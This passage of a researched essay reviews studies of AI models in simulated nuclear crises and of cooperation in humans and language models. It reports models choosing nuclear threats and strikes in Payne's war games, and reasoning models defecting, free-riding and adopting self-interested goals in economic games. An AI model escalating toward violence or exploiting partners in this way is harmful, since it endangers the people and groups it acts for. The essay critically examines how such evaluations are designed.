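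The prompt invited the models to consider telling their opponent about an accident, and none ever did. Payne finds that they treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate, and compares this to the human tendency to explain other people's actions by their character. That may be too harsh on the models. Claude went beyond its signal in 70 percent of its moves between 200 and 500 points, and at most 15 percent of moves can have been accidents, so an opponent who assumed that Claude did so deliberately was usually right. A player in a contest over territory also gains little by confessing to an accident if its opponent has no reason to believe the confession.

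### Roles and rungs

The models also played assigned characters. Payne based the two states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One leader is a young, cautious intellectual who worries about looking weak. The other is "unpredictable, cunning, dramatic", and his decision style is "intuitive with bravado". Payne calls Gemini "The Madman", partly because it described its own unpredictability as a tool. But in one of those passages Gemini put "intuitive with bravado" in quotation marks, so it was citing its briefing. Claude, playing a rising power, likewise wrote that it had to act decisively because the scenario said the opportunity might not come again. Payne counts this kind of reasoning as evidence for a theory about rising powers, though the idea apparently came from the prompt.

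His reply to the general objection is that every model played both leaders and the differences between models persisted. This is a good answer to the claim that the roles explain those differences. But we still can't tell from it how much escalation the Cold War setting added to all the games, since both leaders come from the same script.

The order of the rungs is also open to dispute. Announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration scores higher than all-out conventional war, and threatening cities scores higher than several actual tactical strikes. Claude evidently considered a threat against cities (850) milder than a tactical strike on a battlefield (450), since it justified the threat as a way to apply pressure "while staying below actual nuclear use". It treated this threat as its limit and never chose strategic war. If a model thinks threats are milder than strikes, its peak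 of 850 may reflect an attempt to avoid using nuclear weapons.

Experts do not agree on the order either. Jensen and colleagues point out that a standard dataset of disputes between states classes a nuclear alert as a display of force, which ranks below a conventional attack, while Kahn ranked conventional war below nuclear threats. They therefore make no claim about which of the two is more escalatory.

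Payne's scale includes both threats and strikes, which makes them easy to confuse in a summary. Payne labels moves of 450 or more "tactical use" and reports such use in 95 percent of games, although the options at 850 and 950 are threats. In King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), the same figure refers to threats. According to the paper, at least one side made nuclear signals in every game, and both did in 95 percent. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that opponents de-escalated 25 percent of the time after an enemy used nuclear weapons, but that figure covers all nuclear-level moves, including announcements. For moves of 450 or more, Payne gives the de-escalation rate as 18 percent in one place and 14 in another. He told Axios that the models are "sanguine about crossing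 the nuclear threshold", which is a claim about their character. His paper is more careful, and War on the Rocks called it thoughtful and better caveated than most of the headlines.

### The same question five times

Jensen and colleagues tested models on separate scenarios rather than a continuing crisis, which let them collect many more answers. Their benchmark has 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, 76 about escalation and 25 each about arms control, proliferation and non-proliferation. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country has to decide and adding sentences that raise the pressure. Eight models, in the role of an adviser, recommended one of the options in each prompt. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options reshuffled each time, for a total of about 380,000 responses.

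In the escalation scenarios, the five options were to do nothing further, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force. The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8 percent (ERNIE 4.5) to 23 percent (GLM-4.7) of responses, compared with 40 percent expected from random choice. Nearly all of the nuclear choices were threats. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

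GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. In the benchmark, fewer than one in 10,000 of its escalation responses recommended using nuclear weapons. In Payne's games with a deadline, it reached 450 or more every time and sometimes launched strikes. The settings differ in many ways, including the model's role, the available actions and the presence of an opponent who hits back. Still, a general willingness to use nuclear weapons should have shown up in both. The contrast fits better with a model that adapts to the demands of a particular game.

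For Jensen and colleagues, a pattern counts as a tendency only when it survives changes that ought to make no difference, such as repeating the question. Many of the answers do not meet that standard. Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 percent of escalation prompts, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24 percent of prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

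A model whose answers vary between runs can still have a tendency. DeepSeek chose nuclear options in about 20 percent of its responses. If it had done so with the same probability on every prompt, about two thirds of its prompts would have produced a mixture of nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Only 42 percent did, so its choices depended partly on the situation and partly on chance. One answer from such a model is very weak evidence about its tendency, but its rate over thousands of answers can be quite informative. A consistent model is not necessarily a restrained one, since Gemini was the most consistent on escalation and also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

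The country a model advised affected its choices more than the pressure did. On average, models chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan, and 10 percent for the United States. In otherwise identical scenarios, GLM's rate was 55 percent for North Korea and 13 percent for the United States. Claude was an exception and chose nuclear options most often for Pakistan. Some of these differences may be sensible, because Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. The models also drew on what they knew of each state's policy. In a sample that Jensen and colleagues read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. When a model adapts its advice to the client in this way, its answers partly describe the client and are a poor guide to the model's own preferences.

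The added sentences said that the state's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. When they mentioned a strategic strike, nuclear choices rose significantly for three models, by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The versions that mentioned a tactical strike had a significant effect only on DeepSeek. Jensen and colleagues didn't test the survival warning without mentioning a strike, so their results don't show which part the models responded to.

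They also checked whether the fixed list of options had forced models into answers they would not otherwise have given. For a tenth of the scenarios, they added "None of the above" and asked any model that chose it what it would recommend instead. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses and 28 of 72 responses in the other domains. Two experts compared the 40 resulting proposals with the original options. For 28 proposals, at least one expert found a match with the option that the same model had usually chosen before. Of the remaining 12, eight leaned towards restraint or cooperation and four towards force. Only one of the 40 included anything nuclear.

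The free-response check most affects how to interpret the arms-control results. In the main run, GLM refused to cooperate in 72 percent of arms-control responses and Gemini in 69 percent, but the menu offered only "cooperate" and "do not cooperate". When models could write their own answer, they rejected both options in 14 of 24 cases, and each time they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Some of the refusals in the main run may therefore have come from models that were willing to cooperate on conditions they had no way to state.

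### What would justify the word "disposition"?

Before attributing escalation to a model's disposition, a researcher should check that the model understands the options. She could show it two descriptions at a time, without the scores, and ask which is more escalatory. Thirty options make 435 pairs, few enough to ask about each in both orders. If the model's ranking differs from the researcher's, she should also analyse its moves using its own ranking. To test whether the model understands the rules, she could ask it which side gains ground when one state attacks and the other holds still.

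The next control is to reverse the incentives in Payne's simulation by giving territory to the state that chose the lower rung, telling the models so, and keeping the stories and deadlines the same. A model that had escalated in order to win should now hold back. If a model had passed the test on the rules but kept threatening cities even though this now made it lose, it would be showing something closer to aggression. To test cooperation, the game also needs an outcome that both sides prefer to fighting. For instance, it could take points from both sides for every city or army they lose. Each story should run with and without a deadline, and with and without the Cold War characters.

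Repeating the simulation is the easiest control. GPT-5.2 reached 450 in 9 of 14 games, and with so few games its underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 85 percent. Estimating the rate to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 games per condition. Researchers can also replay a decisive turn, such as the one on which GPT-5.2 ordered several strikes, and have the model choose 50 times from the same history. The analysis should use the move the model chose, before any accident changes it.

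A human baseline is harder to arrange. Payne calls the models' use of nuclear weapons remarkably high by historical standards, but real leaders knew that real people would die. The models should instead be compared with people playing the same game, with the same 30 options, briefings and victory rule. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers either, partly because experts disagree so much that they would need a wide range of people. Critics in War on the Rocks argue that games played only by models are not wargames, because wargaming is a method for studying how people think, but they accept that such games can help researchers study the models. If human players also refused to concede and threatened cities as the deadline approached, the refusal would mostly be due to the game. If they settled where the models fought, under the same rules and with the same understanding of the options,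 it would be much more reasonable to attribute the models' behavior to a disposition.

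## Do people with higher cognitive ability cooperate more?

Intelligence tests measure part of strategic competence. In several repeated games, people who score higher on these tests cooperate more. But repetition can make cooperation profitable, so higher scorers may just be better at noticing and earning that profit.

### When cooperation pays a selfish player

In the earlier example with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a selfish player whose partner never forgives a defection has no reason to defect first if δ, the chance of another round, is at least one half. For any payoffs T, R, P and S, the same comparison shows that steady cooperation pays at least as well as defecting now when

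R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The sucker's payoff S does not appear in the threshold because a player already in a cooperative match risks nothing by continuing. S matters when she decides whether to start cooperating with a stranger.

### Comparing universities

In *Are smarter groups more cooperative*, Jones (2008) pooled repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at many universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for every 100 points in their school's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test. Jones writes on Econlib that he also recorded other features of each study, such as whether the school was private and whether the students played for cash.

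The result held up in several robustness checks, but students at selective universities differ from others in many ways besides test scores. A school average also cannot show which students in a session cooperated, so researchers have to test the players themselves to find out.

### Sorting players by test score

In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) studied University of Warwick students in the laboratory on two days. On the first day, the students took a Raven test, a common measure of general intelligence in which people complete visual patterns. They also filled in a personality questionnaire, and most made choices between lotteries that measured their attitude to risk. On the second day, students with higher and lower Raven scores attended separate sessions. Nobody told them why, and of about 100 students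 asked afterwards, only one or two guessed that intelligence was the reason.

In each session, the students played repeated prisoner's dilemmas for 45 minutes, with a new random partner for each one. Each player earned 48 points in a round if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. The threshold for these payoffs is only 2/25, or 0.08, and in the main version δ was 0.75. A student who defected on a cooperating partner gained 2 points in that round. If the partner then defected for the rest of the match, she lost 23 points in each later round, and there were three later rounds on average.

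Higher- and lower-scoring groups cooperated about equally often in the first five matches, but the higher-scoring groups then reached 80 to 90 percent cooperation while the lower-scoring groups stayed at about 40 percent. Proto and colleagues estimate that 44 percent of lower scorers were playing "always defect" in the last five matches, compared with 4 percent of higher scorers. Even among lower scorers, always defecting earned 29 points a round, while conditional cooperation would have earned 36. Higher scorers also decided faster and so played more matches, but a gap of 43 to 21 percent remained after equal numbers of matches.

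Some of the gap arose because students of any ability had less reason to cooperate when grouped with lower scorers. At equal experience, a student who switched from "always defect" to conditional cooperation would have gained 11.7 points a round in a higher-scoring group but only 6.8 in a lower-scoring one, where more partners defected.

### A shorter future

If higher scorers were simply more willing to cooperate, they should also have cooperated more when matches were shorter. Proto and colleagues reran the game with δ at 0.5, and cooperation stayed low in both kinds of group, except in one of the four higher-scoring sessions, where it rose. The researchers excluded that session when they described the groups as similar. With so few sessions, it is hard to tell whether the rise was due to chance.

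Cooperation was still an equilibrium in the shorter game, because its δ of 0.5 is far above the required 0.08, but starting to cooperate takes more trust. Opening with cooperation against someone who always defects loses 13 points (l). With a partner who cooperates until betrayed, steady cooperation earns more over the match than steady defection, and this gain (g) is 67 points if δ is 0.75 and 21 if it is 0.5. Under the stag hunt rule, l/(g + l), a player should cooperate if she thinks at least 16 percent of partners cooperate until betrayed in the longer game, or 38 percent in the shorter one.

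At the end of the shorter game, about 40 percent of higher scorers and 23 percent of lower scorers were playing conditional strategies. Defection was therefore the best reply in the lower-scoring groups, while defection and conditional strategies earned about the same in the higher-scoring ones. Lower scorers who defected in the shorter game were mostly playing well, but those who always defected in the longer game were losing money.

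### Games without a temptation

After seeing the prisoner's dilemma results, Proto and colleagues suspected that lower scorers knew the right plan but sometimes dropped it for an immediate gain. Psychologists call a related failure goal neglect, in which a person can state a rule but still not apply it. The researchers then chose three more games to test their explanation, all with δ at 0.75.

One game was a stag hunt, and another was the battle of the sexes. In the battle of the sexes, two players earn nothing unless they choose the same option. Each prefers a different option, and the player whose preferred option is chosen earns 48 while the other earns 25. The fair solution is to take turns. The third game adds a compromise, in which both players give way and earn 48 each. If only one gives way, she gets 12 and the other gets 52. If neither does, each gets 10.

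The table shows what a player immediately gains or loses by breaking the cooperative pattern, and how often players broke it once it was established.

| Game | Immediate effect of departing | Departures (percent) | Link with test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Gains 2 | 2.5 | Higher scorers departed less |
| Battle of the sexes with compromise | Gains 4 | 7.4 | Higher scorers departed less |
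| Stag hunt | Loses 23 | 0.8 | None detected |
| Battle of the sexes | Loses 25 or 48 | 1.9 | Weak |

In the stag hunt, both groups soon settled on hunting stag. In the ordinary battle of the sexes, the two groups earned about the same, though higher scorers were more likely to take turns. In the game with a compromise, as in the prisoner's dilemma, higher scorers were better at keeping to the pattern that benefited both players.

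In the prisoner's dilemma, a rise in score of one tenth of the range cut the odds of breaking off mutual cooperation by about 40 percent, after adjusting for personality, risk attitude, age, sex and cultural background. The contrast with the stag hunt is less certain than it looks, because players there broke off mutual cooperation so rarely that the estimate, taken alone, is consistent with no effect or with one as large as in the prisoner's dilemma.

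### Errors and mixed groups

Outside the laboratory, people of different abilities interact. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, ran the longer prisoner's dilemma again with 214 participants in Heidelberg. About half played in sessions with people on the same side of the median test score, and the rest played in mixed sessions.

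In the first 20 matches, lower scorers playing among themselves cooperated 22 percentage points less often than people in mixed sessions, and higher scorers playing among themselves cooperated 10 points more often. The higher scorers' lead over the mixed sessions later shrank and was no longer significant, but the lower scorers remained 22 points behind. Mixing raised cooperation and earnings overall and benefited lower scorers, but higher scorers earned less than they did among themselves. Because the researchers decided who played with whom, this is stronger evidence about the effect of partners than a correlation with test scores would be.

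Proto and colleagues also looked for two kinds of mistake. In an error of transition, a player loses track of her plan, for instance by treating a partner who has just cooperated as if he had defected. In an error of action, she knows what the plan requires but does the opposite. The table shows the estimated rates of both errors and how often "always defect" was among the strategies that best fitted a player's choices, all in percent.

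| Players | Errors of action | Errors of transition | "Always defect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher scorers, separate | 2.8 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Higher scorers, mixed | 3.3 | 1.6 | 8 |
| Lower scorers, mixed | 4.2 | 2.0 | 13 |
| Lower scorers, separate | 7.1 | 2.7 | 29 |

Small error rates add up over a match. Suppose two cooperators play four rounds, the average length of a match, and each independently makes errors of action at the rate for their group. Two higher scorers from separate sessions would finish without an error 80 percent of the time, and two lower scorers 55 percent of the time.

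Errors also change which strategy is worth choosing. A player who always defects has nothing to keep track of, while conditional strategies lose value when a mistake sets off retaliation. In Proto and colleagues' model of how strategies spread, a higher error rate makes a population more likely to end up defecting and favours strategies that never forgive over those that do.

The higher scorers' behaviour fits this. After a partner defected, they were less likely to cooperate in the next round in mixed sessions than in sessions with only other higher scorers. A researcher who saw only the mixed sessions might have thought them less forgiving by nature. People tend to respond differently when chance reverses a move, as in the noisy games described earlier, perhaps because punishment cannot prevent random errors.

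The researchers inferred these error rates by finding the strategy that best fitted each block of five matches and counting any choice that did not fit it as an error, so a deliberate experiment or a change of mind would count too. The link with individual IQ scores is also modest. Ten more IQ points went with about 1 percentage point fewer errors of action, a result that was only marginally significant, and half a percentage point fewer errors of transition.

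### When cooperation does not pay

In a one-shot social dilemma, where cooperation never benefits a selfish player, we might expect more skilled players to cooperate less. Some of the evidence on confusion is consistent with this. In Burton-Chellew and Guérin's experiment, participants who understood the payoffs were less likely than others to give to computers.

In *Intelligence and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Good Experiments*, Mekvabishvili reports a similar pattern in a 20-round public goods game. When everyone started with the same amount, more intelligent people contributed less and expected less from others. The pattern disappeared in a second study, where players started with unequal amounts. The lower expectations make the first result ambiguous, because a conditional cooperator who correctly expects others to give little also gives little.

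Slower thinking might have a similar effect. The social heuristics hypothesis holds that intuition favours what usually benefits people in daily life, which is often cooperation, while deliberation favours what benefits them in the situation at hand. *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, a meta-analysis of 67 studies with 17,647 participants, tested the prediction that deliberation undermines cooperation when cooperating doesn't benefit the player. But these studies manipulated how people thought and did not compare people of different ability, and someone who reasons well can still cooperate by habit.

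In *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2009) had 1,000 trainee truck drivers play a trust game. Trainees with better cognitive skills sent their partners more money, even after the researchers controlled for the hope of making a profit. Selfish reasoning predicts the opposite, because a selfish receiver returns nothing and a sender who expects this sends nothing. As receivers, the more skilled trainees returned more than others did after a large transfer and less after a small one. Higher skill was thus associated with responding more strongly to the partner's behavior, which is not quite the same as being more generous.

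The two studies used different games and different participants, and both are correlational, so neither refutes the other. Together they suggest that a high test score does not predict selfishness or generosity across games in general.

### Patience, forecasts or values?

Patience explains very little of why higher scorers cooperated more in the Warwick and Heidelberg sessions, which were over within about an hour. Burks and colleagues found that people with better cognitive skills are more patient, and this could matter in dealings that last for years. But if a player values a point in the next round at a fraction β of a point now, cooperation in these sessions only requires βδ to reach the threshold of 0.08. With δ at 0.75, β need only be 0.11, so even an extremely impatient student should have kept a cooperative match going.

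Better forecasts are a more plausible cause. The truck trainees with better skills predicted other people's behaviour more accurately. In Heidelberg, people whose earlier partners had opened with cooperation were more likely to do so themselves, which suggests that they learned what kind of partner to expect. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because higher scorers trusted lower scorers less. Disclosure did not change the players' skills, so expectations alone can shift cooperation. But in two early Warwick sessions, students learned their own score and the session's average, and cooperation did not seem to change.

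The evidence that people with higher scores have different values is weaker. Test scores did not predict first-round cooperation in either city, though a difference in goodwill should already have been visible then. Warwick students in the two kinds of group were also about equally likely to say they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice. Agreeableness, a trait that includes altruism and trust, showed nearly the reverse pattern. When Proto and colleagues sorted students by this trait, the more agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more often in the first round, but the difference largely faded with experience. Groups of more conscientious students cooperated less, apparently because they were more cautious.

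Fewer errors and better learning therefore explain the repeated-game results best, although researchers cannot assign intelligence at random, so something correlated with it could be responsible. Education is an unlikely cause in the Warwick experiment, because everyone was at university, nearly all sessions excluded students of economics and game theory, and the mix of degree courses was similar across sessions. Attitude to risk is also an unlikely cause, because the researchers controlled for it and *Cognitive ability and risk aversion*, a meta-analysis, found that its link with ability is weaker than some earlier studies had suggested. Effort is harder to rule out, since a student who tries hard on a pattern test may also concentrate harder on the game. Both experiments paid for correct answers, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

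The best evidence that people with higher cognitive ability are more willing to help comes from outside the laboratory. In *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, Elinder and Erixson (2025) linked Swedish records of cognitive ability to charitable giving, voting and ownership of environmentally friendly cars for 1.2 million people. Higher ability was associated with more of all three. The associations held when the researchers compared twins with each other, which removes much of the influence of family background, and income, education and family situation explained only a small part of them. Giving to charity seldom brings a material return, so the foresight that sustains cooperation in repeated games does not explain it well. But the records do not show what people believed their money or vote would achieve, and people with higher ability may give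 more partly because they know more about where help is useful.

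## Do more capable AI models cooperate more, or only look as if they do?

In the repeated games at Warwick and Heidelberg, people with higher test scores cooperated more because they made fewer errors and learned faster, with little sign that they had more goodwill. Whenever a new AI model gets a higher cooperation score than the last one, its developers face the same question of whether it is more skilled or more disposed to cooperate.

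A more capable model can score higher on a test of cooperation even if its disposition is the same. It makes fewer mistakes in carrying out a cooperative plan, which matters more the longer the plan is. It may predict others better, so that in a stag hunt it doesn't settle for hares out of a groundless fear that its partner will. It may work out that steady cooperation in a repeated game earns more than one betrayal. It may also recognise the test and give the answer the testers seem to want.

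Capability can also lower a cooperation score. A careful player sees that defecting earns more in a one-shot dilemma, while a careless one sometimes cooperates by accident. The careful player also notices that a game has a last round, finds ways to exploit a generous partner, and follows a prompt to earn as much as possible.

The logit rule produces both effects in a single player. The careless egoist from the earlier example loses 1.5 euros by cooperating and has a precision of 0.565. The table shows what percentage of the time she cooperates as her precision rises, both in that game and in one where cooperating gains her 1.5 euros, perhaps because her partner will reward it later.

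| Precision | Cooperating loses her 1.5 euros | Cooperating gains her 1.5 euros |
|---|---|---|
| 0.565 | 30 | 70 |
| 1.13 | 16 | 84 |
| 2.26 | 3 | 97 |

She gives no weight to how much money her partner gets in any row. A researcher who tested her only in the second game would think that skill had made her kinder, and one who tested her only in the first would think it had made her greedier.

### Larger networks in two video games

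Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) found this pattern in programs that learned two simple video games by trial and error, as reported in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. In Gathering, two players collect apples and can fire a beam that briefly removes the other from the game. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and the reward for catching it is higher if both are close by.

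When given larger neural networks, the players became more aggressive in Gathering and hunted together more in Wolfpack. Attacking is the hard skill in Gathering because a player has to aim at a moving rival, while cooperating is the hard skill in Wolfpack because both wolves have to reach the prey at the same time. The rewards were the same for small and large networks, so a change in goals cannot explain the difference.

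Even in Wolfpack, cooperation was sometimes simply the best plan. In other settings, the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues measured created a dilemma, matching a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt, or chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way.

### Do language models give less when they reason?

In early tests of language models, Chan and colleagues found that larger versions of GPT-3 chose cooperative options more often if their developer had trained them to follow instructions. Without that training, size made little difference, so cooperation did not come from scale alone. The largest model also cooperated much less when the prompt asked it to act as a game theorist, which suggests that it could defect when given a reason to.

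Reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of thought before answering, seemed to reverse the trend. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared four pairs of models, each pair from one company, with extended reasoning in one model and not the other. They ran each game 100 times and gave the models no goal. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player could keep 100 points or give them to a partner, who would receive 200. In the public goods game, four players could each keep 100 points or contribute them, and each contributed point returned half a point to every player (an MPCR of 0.5). In the dictator game, the model could give any part of its 100 points to a partner who had none. The table shows how often the models cooperated and how much they gave, in percent.

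| Models, without and with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95, 16 | 96, 20 | 50, 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96, 3 | 100, 2 | 47, 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3, 0 | 23, 0 | 49, 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 100, 96 | 99, 93 | 41, 32 |

In every pair, the model cooperated less with reasoning than without it, but DeepSeek-V3 mostly defected even without reasoning, while Claude kept cooperating when it reasoned. Only the Claude pair compares the same model with reasoning off and on, and its cooperation in the two dilemmas fell by just 4 to 6 points. The much larger gap between GPT-4o and o1 could partly reflect other differences in their training.

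Li and Shirado also tested GPT-4o against itself. Making it reason through five or six steps before deciding cut its cooperation in the public goods game by about 60 percent, and with 15 steps it cooperated a third of the time. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself. In one example, the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", although the prompt had not asked it to be selfish. GPT-4o apparently adopted a selfish goal while reasoning, as well as calculating how to play.

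Results from the dictator game complicate the idea that reasoning makes models greedy. The partner has no move in this game, so a model does not have to predict what the partner will do, and one that wanted only points would give nothing. But o1 gave away 42 percent on average and kept everything in only 16 percent of trials, so something other than greed probably explains its defection in the other two games. It may have expected the others to defect, or it may have recognised a dilemma and given the textbook answer. Li and Shirado did not ask the models what they expected, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

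Groups of models with better reasoning did not earn more either. In a ten-round public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o models earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 models earned 740. These figures seem to be the group's gain over what it would have had if every player had kept all their points, with a maximum possible gain of 4,000. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. Even a selfish player who cared about later rounds would want to avoid that result, so o1's low cooperation could reflect a lack of foresight or trust as much as a lack of goodwill. However, the models were not told at the start that the game would continue.

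### Contributions and punishment

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of the same model play a longer public goods game of 15 rounds. In each round, an agent chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to a pot, which grew by 60 percent before the group shared it equally. Each agent also had 20 tokens for rewards and punishments. A token spent on a reward gave another agent one token, while a token spent on punishment took three away. Without punishment, each agent would end a round with 52 tokens if everyone contributed everything, or 40 if nobody contributed. The prompt described the rules without stating a goal.

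| Model | Average contribution | Agents contributing 5 tokens or fewer (percent) | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69 | 39.8 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51 | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30 | 37.0 |

People in the experiment that inspired this one contributed 18.3 tokens. All four models without extended reasoning, including two not in the table, contributed more than any of the reasoning models, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models struggle to cooperate. But o3-mini, the only model compared at different reasoning settings, contributed more on average the more it reasoned across its three settings. At the highest setting, though, its agents split into large contributors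 and free riders.

Those extra contributions did not help the group. With contributions of 12.6 tokens and no punishment, each agent would have earned about 47.5 tokens a round, but the agents earned 37.0, less than if they had all done nothing. Rewards only move tokens between agents, so most of the missing tokens must have been lost to punishment. High-reasoning o3-mini would therefore rank above the low-reasoning version by contributions but below it by joint earnings.

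### Newer models and the instruction to earn points

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models, the newest of which were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In one-shot dilemmas, all the modern models defected nearly every time, including two that did not use extended reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even models like these two on text written by reasoning models.

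In Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, only GPT-4o, by far the oldest model, still cooperated about half the time, and in their public goods game it contributed only about 20 percent of the time. Li and Shirado had measured 95 percent cooperation for GPT-4o in a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs apart from scale, and 96 percent in a public goods game with the same MPCR of 0.5. Tewolde and colleagues told the models to maximise their own points, labelled the options A0 and A1, and asked for a probability for each. Li and Shirado stated no goal and described the cooperative options as giving or contributing. Differences in the prompt can evidently change one model's score by more than the gap between many pairs of models.

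Some of GPT-4o's remaining cooperation was probably due to error. Tewolde and colleagues saw that it sometimes recognised the best action for itself but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". The modern models instead played as the instruction implied.

The same models cooperated far more once cooperation was in their own interest. In one version, the two players could delegate their decision to a mediator, a program with a published plan. A mediator might cooperate if both players delegate and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then at least as good as any alternative, whatever the partner does, so even a purely selfish player should do it. On a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates, average earnings across four dilemmas rose from 0.07 in the one-shot games to 0.70 with mediators and 0.80 with contracts in which players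 promised each other payments. GPT-4o and the small model Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator that the players had chosen. The stronger models therefore looked less cooperative than GPT-4o without a mediator and more cooperative with one.

### The chance of another round

Repeating the game also raised cooperation, though in an odd way. After each round, the game continued with a fixed probability stated in the prompt. Tewolde and colleagues varied this probability in the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. With these payoffs, players' average earnings equal 1 plus the share of cooperative moves, so the cooperation rates in the table, in percent, follow from the published earnings. In the reputation games, partners changed every round, and players could see either a partner's recent record or a fuller history that included the partner's earlier partners.

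| Chance of another round | Same partner | New partners, recent record | New partners, fuller history | Conditional cooperators needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 86 | 54 | 47 | 43 |
| 0.8 | 77 | 41 | 36 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 84 | 32 | 41 | 11 |

The last column applies the rule used for the Warwick games to a selfish player who keeps the same partner. It shows the minimum share of partners who must cooperate until she defects for her to gain by cooperating in the first round. Against a partner who never forgives a defection, always cooperating earns her 1.3 points more than always defecting when the chance of another round is 0.7, and 8 points more when it is 0.9.

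If the models cooperated because they had weighed these future earnings, they should have cooperated more at 0.9 than at 0.7. With the same partner, they did not. With new partners, they tended to cooperate less when the expected future was longer, which Tewolde and colleagues call counterintuitive. The models do defect when a game cannot continue, so they distinguish that case from a game that may continue. They may be following a textbook rule of thumb, such as "defect in a one-shot game, cooperate in a repeated one", which requires no calculation.

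The evidence against calculated cooperation has limits. In the repeated game, cooperation can benefit a selfish player whenever the chance of another round is at least 0.5, and all three tested values are above that. Even a selfish model would cooperate at each value if it confidently predicted that its partner would reciprocate, and cooperation rates of around 80 percent leave little room for an increase. A chance of 0.2 would be a better test, because a selfish player should then defect. The reputation results don't have this ceiling problem, but they come from one game and a few repetitions.

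Tewolde and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons that the models wrote. The most common were to maximise their own earnings and to play an equilibrium, and the researchers conclude that the models understand why a selfish player might cooperate. A model can give its own gain as a reason without calculating it, so these reasons are consistent with either a rule of thumb or a calculation. Chan and colleagues had likewise found no significant difference between telling much older models that a game was one-shot and telling them it was repeated. All the models in these studies have successors, which may calculate better.

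### What cooperation benchmarks score

Some benchmarks deliberately make cooperation the skilful choice. In the board game Diplomacy, seven powers fight over territories called supply centres until one of them wins. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changes the rules so that each year a player gains a point for every centre it holds and loses a point for every military unit it has. There is no winner, and players try to collect as many points as they can. Disarming raises a player's score if its neighbours disarm too, but is dangerous if they do not.

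Mukobi and colleagues wanted skilled play to depend more on abilities that help everyone cooperate than on betrayal. In a simplified version of their game, they proved that it is a Nash equilibrium for all players to take the neutral centres and then disarm, as long as the others are ready to punish anyone who attacks. Selfish players can therefore also score highly if they can plan and deter attacks.

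*Welfare Diplomacy: Benchmarking Language Model Cooperation* scored each group by its Nash welfare, which multiplies the players' points together and so, for a given total, is lower when the points are unequal. For two players, the square root of the product is 5 if each earns 5, but 3 if one earns 9 and the other 1. The larger models of the time, GPT-4 and Claude 2, tended to score higher than smaller ones. But each model played only against copies of itself, so an agent that disarmed out of naivety could score as well as one that disarmed because it had a credible way to punish attackers.

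A second test separated cooperative disposition from strategic competence. The researchers added a player that behaved peacefully until the others had few units left and then attacked them. Even a single such player profited. The language models kept attributing peaceful motives to it long after it had attacked them, and often failed to defend themselves. Their high welfare scores had depended partly on never meeting a player who would exploit them. Skill at sustaining cooperation includes the ability to deter exploitation, which the models lacked.

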